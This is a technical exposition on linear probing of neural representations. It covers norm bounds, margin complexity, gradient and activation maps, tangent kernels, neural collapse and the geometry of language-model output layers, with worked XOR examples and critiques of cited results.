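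The bound also shows when a probe has learned nothing general. Ben-David and colleagues call an embedding trivial if it gives each of the N possible inputs its own dimension. Every input vector then has length 1, and the probe needs a weight of 1 or −1 in every dimension to output labels of 1 and −1, so its weight vector has length √N. The sampling bound becomes √(N/n), which falls below 1 only when the sample size n is larger than N.

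### How many concepts fit under one bound

A limit on length also restricts how many concepts one map can represent. Boix-Adserà proves this for ANDs of k binary variables, where each variable may be negated, as in "x3 is on and x7 is off". Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that each AND in a set has a probe no longer than τ with a root-mean-square error of at most 2^(−k−2). Then the set has at most

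2^(3k+4)·τ²·E‖φ‖²

members, where E‖φ‖² is the average squared length of the representation.

The lemma is false as published. It applies the threshold 2^(−k−2) to the mean squared error, but its proof applies that threshold to the root-mean-square error. A counterexample for k = 2 is the map that returns a constant 1 followed by 1,000 inputs coded as 1 and −1. For the AND of inputs a and b, the probe that returns (1 + a + b)/4 has a mean squared error of exactly 1/16, the published threshold. Probes like this exist for all 1,998,000 ANDs of two variables, while the formula allows only about 192,000.

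For k = 2, a short argument shows why a limit exists. With inputs coded as 1 and −1, the AND of a and b equals (1 + a + b + ab)/4. The product ab is specific to this pair of variables, and if all inputs are equally likely, the products for different pairs are uncorrelated. Let v be the average of ab·φ(x) over all inputs x, which measures how much the representation φ(x) varies with ab.

The average of ab times the reading is w·v. If the reading is exact, this equals the average of ab times the AND, which is 1/4. If the reading has a root-mean-square error of 1/16, w·v is still at least 3/16. Since w has length at most τ, v has length at least 3/(16τ). The products for different pairs are uncorrelated, so by Bessel's inequality the squared lengths of all the v's sum to at most E‖φ‖². The number of pairs is therefore at most (16/3)²·τ²·E‖φ‖², or about 28τ²·E‖φ‖². Each pair has four ANDs, and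 the same argument applies to all four because negating a variable only changes signs.

Boix-Adserà's own proof compares two bounds on a determinant and gives a larger constant. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs and 19,800 ANDs. If τ²·E‖φ‖² is 1, the lemma allows at most 1,024 ANDs, and the short argument allows 112. If τ²·E‖φ‖² is 25, the lemma allows 25,600, which is more than the total, while the short argument still limits the set to 2,844. Adding units does not raise these limits unless the representation or the probes also become longer.

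A map can represent all 19,800 ANDs if its output vector is long enough. A map that lists a constant 1, the 100 inputs and their 4,950 products has an output vector of length about 71. Each AND needs four weights of 1/4 or −1/4, so its probe has length 0.5 and τB is about 36. The larger τB raises the sampling bound for 10,000 sampled inputs from 0.05 to 0.36.

Both arguments depend on the inputs being equally likely. Probes can read the AND of every pair of inputs from Hänni and colleagues' random layer, but that result assumes that only a few inputs are on at once, so it does not contradict either argument. Boix-Adserà's algorithm for extracting decision trees from networks uses the lemma to keep the list of candidate ANDs from growing too long.

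### What τ alone hides

A ReLU unit has no natural scale. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function, but the unit's activation and the probe change. The table shows the effect on the XOR network.

| Change to the hidden units | XOR probe | τ for XOR | B | τB for XOR | τB for AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
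| None | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Both multiplied by 10 | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.224 | 22.4 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Only h2 multiplied by 2 | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Only h2 multiplied by 10 | (1, −0.2) | 1.02 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 1.02 |

Multiplying both units by 10 makes the XOR probe ten times shorter, and a large enough factor would bring it under any limit. This rescaling changes nothing of substance, and the product τB stays at 5. A value of τ is therefore uninformative without a value of B. Boix-Adserà's theorems include B as a separate quantity, although the definition mentions only τ.

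Multiplying only h2 by 10 is more troublesome, because τ and τB then move in opposite directions. The length of the XOR probe falls from 2.24 to 1.02, so a researcher who limits probe vectors to length 2 would now accept XOR after rejecting it before. But τB doubles, so the guaranteed margin relative to B halves. AND becomes easier to read by the same measure.

Scaling all units by the same factor doesn't change τB, but changing their relative scales can. For XOR, rescaling the two units can reduce τB to 4 but no lower, and can make it arbitrarily large. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation would also remove the effect of relative scales, but the result would then depend on the dataset used.

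The product τB also depends on whether B is a maximum or an average. In the original network, the four inputs give squared lengths of 0, 1, 1 and 5, with a mean of 1.75. Using the square root of that mean instead of the maximum length lowers the product for XOR from 5 to about 3. The noise-matching argument and the limit on ANDs need only the average, so when B is the maximum, a few unusually long vectors can make τB larger than it needs to be for those purposes.

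### A different norm for next-word probabilities

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give τ and B other meanings. They call a text classification task (τ, B)-natural if some linear classifier, applied to the true probabilities of the next word, has a loss of at most τ and no weight larger than B in absolute value. Their representation map lists one probability for each word in the vocabulary, and it describes the language, not any particular network.

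To classify film reviews, for example, we could give ":)" a weight of 1 and ":(" a weight of −1. Few reviews continue with either, so the readings would be tiny. If all the words that indicate sentiment have a combined probability of 0.01, then B must be at least 100 for a reading to reach 1. Saunshi and colleagues suggest adding a prompt such as "This movie is" after the review, which makes words like "good" and "boring" much more likely. If their combined probability rises to 0.5, a B of 2 could be enough.

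The limit B applies to the largest weight because probabilities add up to 1, so limiting that weight is enough to keep any reading from exceeding B. A probe with weights of 1 or −1 on 1,000 words has a largest weight of 1 but a Euclidean length of about 32. However, limiting only the largest weight loses the sampling bound that doesn't depend on dimension. The noise-matching argument now gives a bound of B·√(V/n), where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and n is the number of examples. With 50,000 words and 10,000 examples, this bound is more than 2B, so it guarantees nothing.

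### The best that any map could do

The product τB depends on a network's representation map, and learning theorists have asked how small the best possible map could make it. Kamath and colleagues define the *margin complexity* of a set of functions with values 1 and −1 as the smallest bound R on the length of the weight vectors that any map can achieve. The map's vectors must have length at most 1, and each function must have a weight vector of length at most R whose reading on every input has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The map may have any number of dimensions, even infinitely many. Rescaling a network's map so that B = 1 changes τ to τB, so no layer of any network can represent the set with τB below the set's margin complexity.

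The *dimension complexity* of the set is the smallest number of dimensions in which some map lets a linear classifier compute each function in the set, with no limit on the weights. A low margin complexity implies a fairly low dimension complexity. Projecting the vectors onto random directions shows that the dimension complexity is at most on the order of R² times the logarithm of the product of the number of functions and the number of inputs.

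However, having few dimensions does not guarantee short weight vectors. Kamath and colleagues describe a set of 2^n functions of n bits for which an exact map needs exponentially many dimensions, at least 2 to a power on the order of n^(1/4). If classifiers may err on a fraction ε of inputs, a randomly chosen map with on the order of n⁴/ε dimensions is enough, but this construction uses extremely large features and weights. Kamath and colleagues leave open whether allowing errors reduces margin complexity as dramatically when one map has to work for every distribution of inputs.

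For some sets of functions, no map achieves a smaller τB than the trivial embedding. A parity function multiplies together a chosen subset of inputs coded as 1 and −1, so 10 inputs have 1,024 parities. By the same argument as for ANDs, any map that represents all of these parities exactly must have a τB of at least √1,024 = 32. The trivial embedding achieves 32 by giving each of the 1,024 combinations of input values its own dimension.

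Ben-David and colleagues consider sets of N concepts over N possible inputs, with a fixed VC dimension (the size of the largest group of inputs that the concepts can label in every possible way). They prove that for large N and a high VC dimension, most such sets have no map with a margin much better than the trivial 1/√N. The result changes little if each classifier may err on a small fraction of inputs.

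They add that the concepts people care about may be exceptions. ANDs and decision lists, for instance, need exponentially fewer dimensions than most sets of concepts do. Thresholds on the numbers from 1 to N are also an exception. Their best margin is about π/(2 ln N), which for a million numbers is roughly 0.11, compared with 0.001 for the trivial embedding. A large collection of concepts can therefore have a small τB only if it is unusual in this way.

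### What penalties and training enforce in practice

Setting a hard limit τ on ‖w‖ is one way to keep a probe's weight vector short. Kamath and colleagues list others, such as choosing the shortest vector with no error on the sample, choosing the shortest with an error of at most ε, or adding a penalty λ‖w‖ to the loss. All of these methods trade error against length, but only the hard limit fixes the maximum length in advance.

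A penalty does limit the probe's length. The fitted probe's loss plus penalty cannot exceed that of the all-zero probe, so its length is at most the all-zero probe's loss divided by λ. For a target that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, the all-zero probe has a mean squared error of 0.5, so with λ = 0.01 the fitted probe's length is at most 50. This limit has the same weakness as τ. If all activations were ten times larger, the probe could be ten times shorter, and the same λ would hardly constrain it.

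Stopping training early can also keep a probe's weight vector short. In the experiments with decision trees, Boix-Adserà states no limit on length but trains each probe for only 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 5,000 weights, 100 such steps would move the weight vector a distance of at most about 7, which in effect limits its length, although nobody chose that limit.

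Weight decay in the network's own training adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so among networks that compute the same function it favours the one with the smallest sum. In the XOR network the squared weights, without the bias, add up to 9. Multiplying h2 by 10 raises the sum to 203, so weight decay would strongly discourage that version. The smallest sum, about 8.5, comes from multiplying h1 by 0.84 and h2 by 1.19, which gives XOR a τB of 4.24. Weight decay helps to determine the relative scales of the units, but it does not limit the weights of a probe for an intermediate concept, because they are not among the network's parameters.

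Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, did test an explicit limit on the length of the weight vector. They trained networks on small graph problems whose solutions follow decision trees, and used all the hidden activations to fit probes for intermediate steps of the computation. They fitted one set of probes without a limit and another with weight vectors no longer than 0.001.

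| Depth of the trees | Test error, no limit | Test error, length at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.206 | 1.935 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 1.270 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.218 |

The limit makes the errors 3.6 to 9.4 times larger. Le and Weber treat a low error under the limit as evidence for the τ-bounded condition, but these results give the condition little support. Le and Weber also don't report a value of B, and without it the limit of 0.001 is hard to interpret. A probe with a weight vector that short can output 1 only for inputs whose representation has a length of at least 1,000.

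The errors for depths 2 and 3 are also suspiciously high. The targets are 0 or 1, so the all-zero probe, which satisfies any limit, has a mean squared error of at most 1. If the table reports mean squared errors, the optimiser did not find the best probe within the limit, and those results reflect the optimiser more than the network.

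## Activations, penultimate layers and gradients as the representation

Le and Weber fitted their probes to all the hidden activations at once, which is also Boix-Adserà's default. The same network might have given a different result with a single layer or the gradient. A short proof shows how the results must relate for some pairs of maps. For other pairs, the relation depends on the network, especially on what training has removed from the penultimate layer.

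### Four maps and their sizes

The table compares the maps of the XOR network with those of a network that has 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one output and a bias on every unit.

| Map | What φ(x) lists | Dimension | In the XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | The activations of a chosen hidden layer | 1,000 | 2 |
| All neurons | The activations of every hidden unit | 3,000 | 2 |
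| Penultimate layer | The activations of the last hidden layer | 1,000 | 2 |
| Gradient | The derivative of the output with respect to each weight and bias | 2,104,001 | 8 |

The XOR network has only one hidden layer, so its three activation maps are the same. Its eight parameters are the four weights into the hidden units, the two biases of those units and the two weights into the output.

In a transformer, an activation map gives one vector per token, so the researcher also has to pick a token or average over several. The gradient map gives one vector for the whole text, because all the tokens share the same parameters.

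### What a larger map inherits from a smaller one

Suppose a larger map contains a smaller one as a block, so that Φ(x) = (φ(x), ψ(x)). If w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input, then the probe (w, 0), which puts zeros on the extra entries, gives

(w, 0)·Φ(x) = w·φ(x) = g(x).

The added zeros don't change the probe's length, so the larger map represents every target function that the smaller map does under the same norm bound τ. The dimension m grows by the number of extra entries. The squared length of Φ(x) is ‖φ(x)‖² + ‖ψ(x)‖², so the representation size B either stays the same or grows.

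Each layer's activations are a subset of the coordinates in the all-neurons map. A concept that is linear in one layer is therefore linear in the all-neurons map at the same τ, and a concept that fails in the all-neurons map fails in every layer at that τ. A concept that is linear in the all-neurons map may not be linear in any single layer, because the probe can combine units from several layers.

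Enlarging the map can raise or lower τB, because B may grow but the probe may get shorter. If we add the XOR network's output to its hidden vector as a third entry, the probe (0, 0, 1) gives XOR. B is still √5, so τB falls from 5 to at most 2.24. But if we add an activation that is unrelated to XOR and reaches 100 on some input, B rises to at least 100 and the probe gets hardly any shorter, so τB rises.

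Le and Weber advise choosing the smallest representation that still satisfies the τ-bounded condition, because m appears in their bounds. The running time in both their theorem and Boix-Adserà's grows as a power of m. A smaller map also supports a stronger claim, since a claim about it implies the same claim about every map that contains it. But nobody knows the smallest map that works in advance. A researcher who tries ten maps and reports the one that passed should test it again on new inputs.

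The proof is about whether a suitable probe exists. It doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted to a sample will do better on the larger map, and in several of the experiments below the fitted probe did worse.

### The gradient map, layer by layer

A unit j begins by computing a weighted sum yj of the previous layer's activations xi, with weights Wij. If Wij increases by a small amount t, then yj increases by t·xi. Let δj be the rate at which the network's output f changes with yj. The output then changes by about t·xi·δj, so

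∂f/∂Wij = xi·δj.

Each derivative is an incoming activation multiplied by a signal from the output side. The derivative for the unit's bias is δj alone.

Backpropagation computes these signals one layer at a time, starting from the output. A unit's activation affects every unit it feeds in the next layer, so we multiply each of those units' signals by the connecting weight and add up the results. If the unit is a ReLU, the sum passes through unchanged when the unit is active and becomes 0 when it is not.

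At the output, f = v1·h1 + v2·h2 + … and the signal is 1, so the derivatives for the output weights are h1, h2 and so on. These form the penultimate activation vector. This vector is a block of the gradient map, so the gradient map represents everything the penultimate layer represents, at the same τ.

Earlier layers have no such guarantee, because their activations appear in the gradient only multiplied by a backpropagated signal. If every unit that receives a given activation is inactive on some input, those signals are 0 and the activation does not appear in the gradient. Neither the all-neurons map nor the gradient map always contains the other.

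A layer with 1,000 incoming activations and 1,000 units has a million weight derivatives, each the product of two numbers from a set of 2,000. A linear probe on the gradient can compute functions that no weighted sum of those 2,000 numbers can, because the product of two binary numbers is their AND.

A researcher may also take the gradient of a loss instead of the gradient of the output, which can change what a probe can read. For a label y, the squared error ½(f − y)² has the gradient (f − y)·∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output. The XOR network makes no errors, so with the correct labels this gradient is zero for all four inputs and a probe can read nothing from it. With the label fixed at 0, the gradient becomes f·∇f, which is zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a probe can read XOR but not AND. A probe can read both from ∇f.

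If the network makes errors, a loss gradient computed with the correct labels also carries the label into the representation through the factor f − y. A probe for the label may then only recover the answer that the researcher supplied.

### What the XOR network's gradient contains

The XOR network's hidden vector is the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no probe can recover x1 from it. The gradient of the output differs between the two inputs. The table follows the usual convention that the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero is 0.

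| x1 | x2 | Weights into the output | Weights into h1 | Bias of h1 | Weights into h2, and its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | −2, −2, −2 |

The derivative with respect to the weight from x1 to h1 is x1, so a probe of length 1 recovers x1 exactly. B doubles from √5 to √20. The three non-zero vectors in the table are linearly independent, so a probe with a constant term can compute any of the 16 binary functions of the two inputs exactly.

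x1 appears in the gradient map through the factor xi, which in the first layer is the raw input. The gradient map of an untrained network contains the raw input in the same way, and nothing after the hidden layer receives information about x1. The presence of x1 in the gradient map is therefore not evidence that the network retains it.

The result does say something about how the network could change. If we raise the weight from x1 to h1 from 1 to 1 + t, for a positive t, the output becomes XOR + t·x1. In general, changing the parameters θ by a small vector w gives

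f(x; θ + w) ≈ f(x; θ) + w·∇f(x; θ).

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights, so a probe on the gradient map is also a set of changes to the parameters. If w·∇f(x) = g(x), then adding w to the parameters adds approximately g to the output. The norm bound τ limits the size of the change, and the approximation is normally reliable only for small changes.

Predictions from the gradient can fail even then. Suppose we raise the weight from x1 to h2 by t. Based on the gradient, the output should fall by 2t for the input (1, 1) and stay the same for the other inputs. But the output also falls by 2t for (1, 0), because h2 was exactly at its threshold there.

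### Tangent kernels and Fisher kernels

A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their representations, φ(x)·φ(x′). Many linear methods need only these inner products, which makes very long vectors such as gradients manageable.

In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) define the tangent kernel by a map that lists the network's output followed by its gradient. They limit τB, the product of the probe's length and the largest representation length. In some very wide networks, the first-order expansion at the initial weights stays accurate throughout training, so training the network is equivalent to fitting a linear model on its initial gradients.

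Malach and colleagues show that this equivalence can fail badly. Their smallest example is XOR with inputs coded as 1 and −1, so the correct label is x1·x2. Most inputs are uniformly random, but a small fraction come from a distribution in which x1 and x2 each average ½. The network has two trainable weights, both starting at 0. Near that point its output is about 2(θ1·x1 + θ2·x2), so its gradient is twice the input. If the small fraction is 2%, no linear model on this gradient can get the loss below 0.49, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0. A single step of gradient descent on the network pushes both weights past a threshold built into it, and it then computes x1·x2 with no error.

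With more inputs, the gap also appears for fixed maps other than the tangent kernel. If the label is the product of 7 out of 128 inputs, there are about 95 billion possible targets, and a map chosen in advance has to work for all of them. Malach and colleagues prove that as such problems grow, every map with a polynomial number of dimensions, or a polynomial τB, has at least one target on which it does at most slightly better than always answering 0. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units, which learned the 7-of-128 function when some of the inputs were biased. The theoretical limit for kernels with as many dimensions as the network has parameters was close to guessing.

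These results concern learning with a map fixed before training. The same work notes that the tangent kernel at the *trained* weights matches the network. This is unsurprising, because the network's output is one of the gradient's entries. A claim about the gradient map therefore depends on the weights at which the gradient is taken, so those weights have to be stated. In the two-input example, XOR goes from almost unreadable to exactly readable after one training step.

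The initial gradient is usually of some use, though. If a network initially outputs 0 for every input and gradient descent then succeeds, the initial tangent kernel must do at least slightly better than always predicting 0. Otherwise, the first gradient wouldn't point towards an improvement, and training couldn't leave its starting point. Malach and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail for other starting points.

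Gradients served as representations long before tangent kernels. In the late 1990s Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler proposed the Fisher kernel for models that assign probabilities to data. Its map sends each example X to the gradient of its log-probability, and the similarity of two examples is

K(X, Y) = φ(X)·F⁻¹φ(Y),

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of the gradient's products with itself. Dividing by F cancels the effect of measuring a parameter in different units. According to Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin (2015), in *Deep Fishing*, practitioners usually replace F with the identity matrix, which gives up that benefit. A language model assigns probabilities to text, so the gradient of its ordinary training loss is, up to sign, the Fisher map. No separate label is necessary because the text supplies its own.

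### What the penultimate layer discards

The penultimate layer of a classifier only has to support the final linear map to the class scores, so training can remove almost all other information from it. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, continuing well after the networks stopped making errors on the training images. The penultimate activations for each class converged towards the class mean. Once the overall mean was subtracted, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another, as far apart as possible. The final layer's weight vectors lined up with these means, so the network ended up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. They called this pattern neural collapse.

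For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means approaches −1/(C − 1), so with ten classes the angle approaches about 96 degrees. If the centred means have length 1, a probe of length 0.9 along one mean, with a constant term of 0.1, gives exactly 1 for that class and 0 for the other nine. A fully collapsed layer linearly represents every function of the class, such as "is an animal", with short probes, but it represents nothing else about the image. The book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that this loses information needed for tasks such as segmentation and image generation.

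Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a simple example of how collapse loses information. Suppose a network learns to sort ten types of image into two groups of five, and its penultimate layer collapses to two points. A classifier using that layer can then identify the type of at most 20% of the images, because all five types in a group share the same point.

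Hui and colleagues found that collapse in real networks often occurred on training images but never on test images, where the variation within each class remained substantial. With more training images, this variation shrank on the test set and grew on the training set. So a researcher may find that the penultimate layer has discarded a distinction, such as the one between cats and dogs, when probing it with training images but not with test images.

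It can also depend on τ. After finite training, the variation within a class is small compared with the distances between classes, but it isn't zero. If that variation is a tenth as large as those distances, a probe that separates cats from dogs has to be roughly ten times as long as one that separates animals from objects.

Hui and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of four image types, saved it at several stages, and retrained each version to tell all eight types apart. The more collapsed versions were less accurate after retraining. This is only indirect evidence about linear probes, because they retrained the whole network. They say linear probes on the fixed features transferred much worse, but they don't give the scores.

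Later work has found collapse in more places, along with more exceptions:

- **Earlier layers.** In a preliminary experiment by Hui and colleagues, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites similar evidence of weaker collapse in intermediate layers.
- **Deep residual networks and transformers.** Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best possible weights give an approximately collapsed last layer, and that the approximation improves with depth. The theorem assumes weight decay and equally common classes, and it doesn't say that training finds those weights.
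- **Ordinary training.** *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that collapse may not occur in standard training.
- **Training without labels.** *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a weaker form, in which features collapse only along the directions that matter for a decision.

Language models are the clearest exception. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped late-layer activations from 14 models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) by the next token in the text. Variance *within* these groups made up 79–91% of the total in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Broad categories of token accounted for only 4–12% in the same 13 models.

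Part of this variance is inevitable, because a context does not fully determine the next token. Two contexts may both precede "she" even if the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. The model computes these probabilities from its final vector, so the vectors must differ. Abrahao proves a version of this for two-token categories, showing that the more the context helps to choose between the tokens, the more the activations must vary.

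Abrahao interprets the variance as stored context, but the measurements only partly support this. The amount of information that context provides predicts how far apart the token averages are within a category, a component that makes up only 4–13% of the variance in the same 13 models. The total variance showed no such relationship, so most of what these layers contain beyond the next token remains unexplained.

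### Image networks: gradients against activations

Gordo and colleagues compared the maps on AlexNet and VGG16, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The new task was to recognise 20 kinds of object in the Pascal VOC photographs. To compute a gradient without knowing the correct label, they used a loss whose target gave every ImageNet class the same probability. They scaled each activation and signal vector to length 1, so B was 1 for the gradients, and used the same penalty setting for every linear classifier.

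These are the mean average precisions on the 2007 photographs, in percent. FC6 and FC7 are the last two hidden layers.

| Representation | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| FC6 activations | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| FC7 activations (penultimate layer) | 79.4 | 89.4 |
| FC6 and FC7 activations together | 79.1 | 89.5 |
| Gradient for FC6's weights | 80.2 | 89.3 |
| Gradient for FC7's weights | 80.9 | 90.0 |
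| Gradient for the output layer's weights | 79.7 | 88.2 |

The gradient for FC7's weights did best on both networks, beating the penultimate layer by 1.5 points on AlexNet and 0.6 on VGG16. It improved the score for 18 of the 20 object categories on AlexNet and 17 on VGG16. That gradient combines FC6's activations with signals from the layers above, but the extra layer alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Adding FC6 to FC7 did not help on either network and slightly reduced the score on AlexNet, even though any probe on FC7 alone is also available on the two layers together.

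For AlexNet, the FC7 gradient has about 16 million entries, compared with 4,096 activations. Comparing two gradients still takes little computation, because their inner product equals the inner product of the activations times the inner product of the backpropagated signals. Two images therefore count as similar only if both their activations and their backpropagated signals are similar.

Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, used the first-order expansion directly. They fitted linear models to a pre-trained image network's output activations, to the gradients for its top convolutional layer or block, and to both together. They also fine-tuned the same top layers, the procedure that a linear model on gradients approximates. CIFAR-10 scores are accuracies and the others are mean average precisions.

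| Pre-training and new task | Activations | Gradients | Both | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation (BiGAN), then CIFAR-10 | 62.87 | 70.14 | 70.51 | 71.78 |
| Jigsaw puzzles, then VOC 2007 | 57.83 | 57.73 | 61.70 | 67.88 |
| ImageNet labels, then VOC 2007 | 83.59 | 84.63 | 84.95 | 84.14 |
| ImageNet labels, then COCO 2014 | 62.98 | 66.33 | 66.45 | 63.43 |

The gradient model came close to fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and beat it after ImageNet pre-training, but fell well short after jigsaw pre-training. Mu and colleagues suggest that solving jigsaw puzzles has less in common with recognising objects. The network then has to change more during fine-tuning, and a first-order expansion is accurate only for small changes.

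Mu and colleagues used random weights to test whether gradients do well just because they carry the raw input and have so many entries. On CIFAR-10, gradients from a fully random network gave 23.09% accuracy, and adding them to the pre-trained activations barely changed accuracy (62.83% against 62.87%). When the network's layers were pre-trained and only the final classifier was random, the gradients alone gave 70.28%, so the useful information came from the pre-trained layers. However, gradients for the top layer also include activations from the layer below, which Mu and colleagues did not give the activation model, so the table may overstate the benefit of the gradients themselves.

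Scores on gradients and activations also measure different things. The 70.14% for gradients shows what the network could do on CIFAR-10 after a small change to its top layer's weights, while the 62.87% for activations shows what a linear classifier can read from the network's current output.

### Gradient features in language models

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to parameters as features in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. These features roughly correspond to the incoming activation xi, the signal δj and their product, respectively. The 15 tasks covered concepts such as gender, emotion and grammatical number.

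For gender, the method takes a text in which the next word is "she", substitutes "he", and records how the activations or gradients differ. Averaging this difference over many texts gives a single direction. Drechsel and Herbold scored detection by how well the direction separates examples of the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. They scored intervention by how much adding the direction changes the probability of the intended next word. They also tried learning the direction with a small encoder and decoder, which usually made detection worse.

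Averaged activations worked best for detection, and averaged parameter gradients worked best for intervention. Averaged activation gradients had about twice the effect of averaged activations, even though both methods edit the same activations, so most of the advantage of gradients for intervention doesn't come from editing the parameters. For activation gradients, this advantage largely disappeared when the method had to use all layers at once.

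Using all layers also hurt detection, with the best single layer doing better on held-out examples in 83.7% of comparisons. Any probe available on one layer is also available on all layers together, but an average difference is not the best probe, and irrelevant layers add noise to it.

The activations came from the position of the word "he" or "she" itself, so the detection scores partly measure whether a probe can recognise a word the model has just read. The gradients also depended on the candidate word, through the loss, so neither test shows that the model represents gender before the word appears.

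The difference in position may also explain part of the intervention result. An edit has to act before the word, but the averaged activations come from the word itself. Drechsel and Herbold could not take them from an earlier position, because the activations before the word are identical for "he" and "she". Sparse autoencoder features do not depend on such pairs, so the researchers could choose those features from earlier activations. This raised the features' average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods.

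Gradients also have a built-in advantage on this measure because a gradient points in the direction that changes the output fastest. In the XOR network, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden vector is (1, −2), the same as the XOR probe. As in the earlier steering example, adding it moves the output five times as far as the correct edit, but also disturbs AND. Drechsel and Herbold required every edit to keep a general language-modelling score at 99% or more of its original value. This rules out broad damage to the model, but an edit that disturbs a related concept could still pass.

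## Theory: the output layer of a language model

A language model computes its next-word probabilities from its penultimate layer using only a linear map and a normalisation. We can therefore work out exactly how a vector used to measure a concept in that layer relates to a vector used to change it.

### Two sets of vectors

Let φ(x) be the penultimate activation vector at the last token of a text x, which we can call the context vector. The final linear map contains one vector γ(y), with the same number of dimensions, for each word y in the vocabulary. The model scores every word by an inner product, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

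P(y | x) = exp(φ(x)·γ(y)) / (the sum of exp(φ(x)·γ(y′)) over all words y′).

The denominator is the same for all words, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = φ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The log-odds of "queen" over "king" is an exact linear function of the context vector. It meets Boix-Adserà's condition with γ(queen) − γ(king) as the probe vector, so τ only has to be as large as the distance between the two word vectors. This holds for any two words, even in an untrained network. The open question is whether one direction works for many pairs of words.

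Context vectors and word vectors have the same number of dimensions but belong to different spaces. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, no probability changes. The angles between word vectors can change, so the model's outputs don't determine those angles. The next section covers this symmetry and others.

The theorems below apply only to this final layer. At earlier layers, attention and non-linear units lie between the activations and the word scores, so the formula for log-odds does not hold.

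### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a binary concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). They then distinguish three things that researchers mean by a linear representation:

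- **Subspace.** The differences γ(woman) − γ(man), γ(queen) − γ(king) and so on all point in the same direction.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe on the context vector gives the log-odds of the concept.
- **Intervention.** Adding a vector to the context vector changes the concept without changing others.

The first theorem shows that the subspace notion implies the measurement notion. If all the difference vectors for a concept are positive multiples of one direction, then by the log-odds formula that direction is a probe for every pair. The multiple can vary between pairs, so the same probe output may correspond to different log-odds for "king" and "queen" than for the French "roi" and "reine". Unlike a probe fitted to text, this direction can't pick up accidental correlations. For example, if the French texts were mostly about men, a fitted probe for gender might partly detect French.

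The second theorem concerns intervention. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". To change gender alone, a steering vector must have a positive inner product with the word direction for gender and a zero inner product with the word direction for every concept that is causally separable from it. Adding such a vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

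A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows the difference:

| Word | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The word direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (1, 1). Adding the gender direction to a context vector raises the log-odds of both "queen" over "king" and "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and none on language. As in the XOR network, the vector for measuring a concept differs from the vector for changing that concept alone.

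### The causal inner product

Steering vectors are hard to find directly because few pairs of texts lead to predictions that differ in only one respect, so Park and colleagues derive them from word directions. They define a *causal inner product* as one under which the word directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Such an inner product has the form uᵀMv for some matrix M, and they prove that multiplying a concept's word direction by M gives its steering vector. The proof requires enough causally separable concepts for their word directions to span the whole space, which has 4,096 dimensions in the model they tested.

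To estimate M, they assume that the values of a randomly drawn vocabulary word on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that the word is French, for example, should barely help us predict its gender. This assumption determines M up to one positive scale per dimension. They set all of these scales to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

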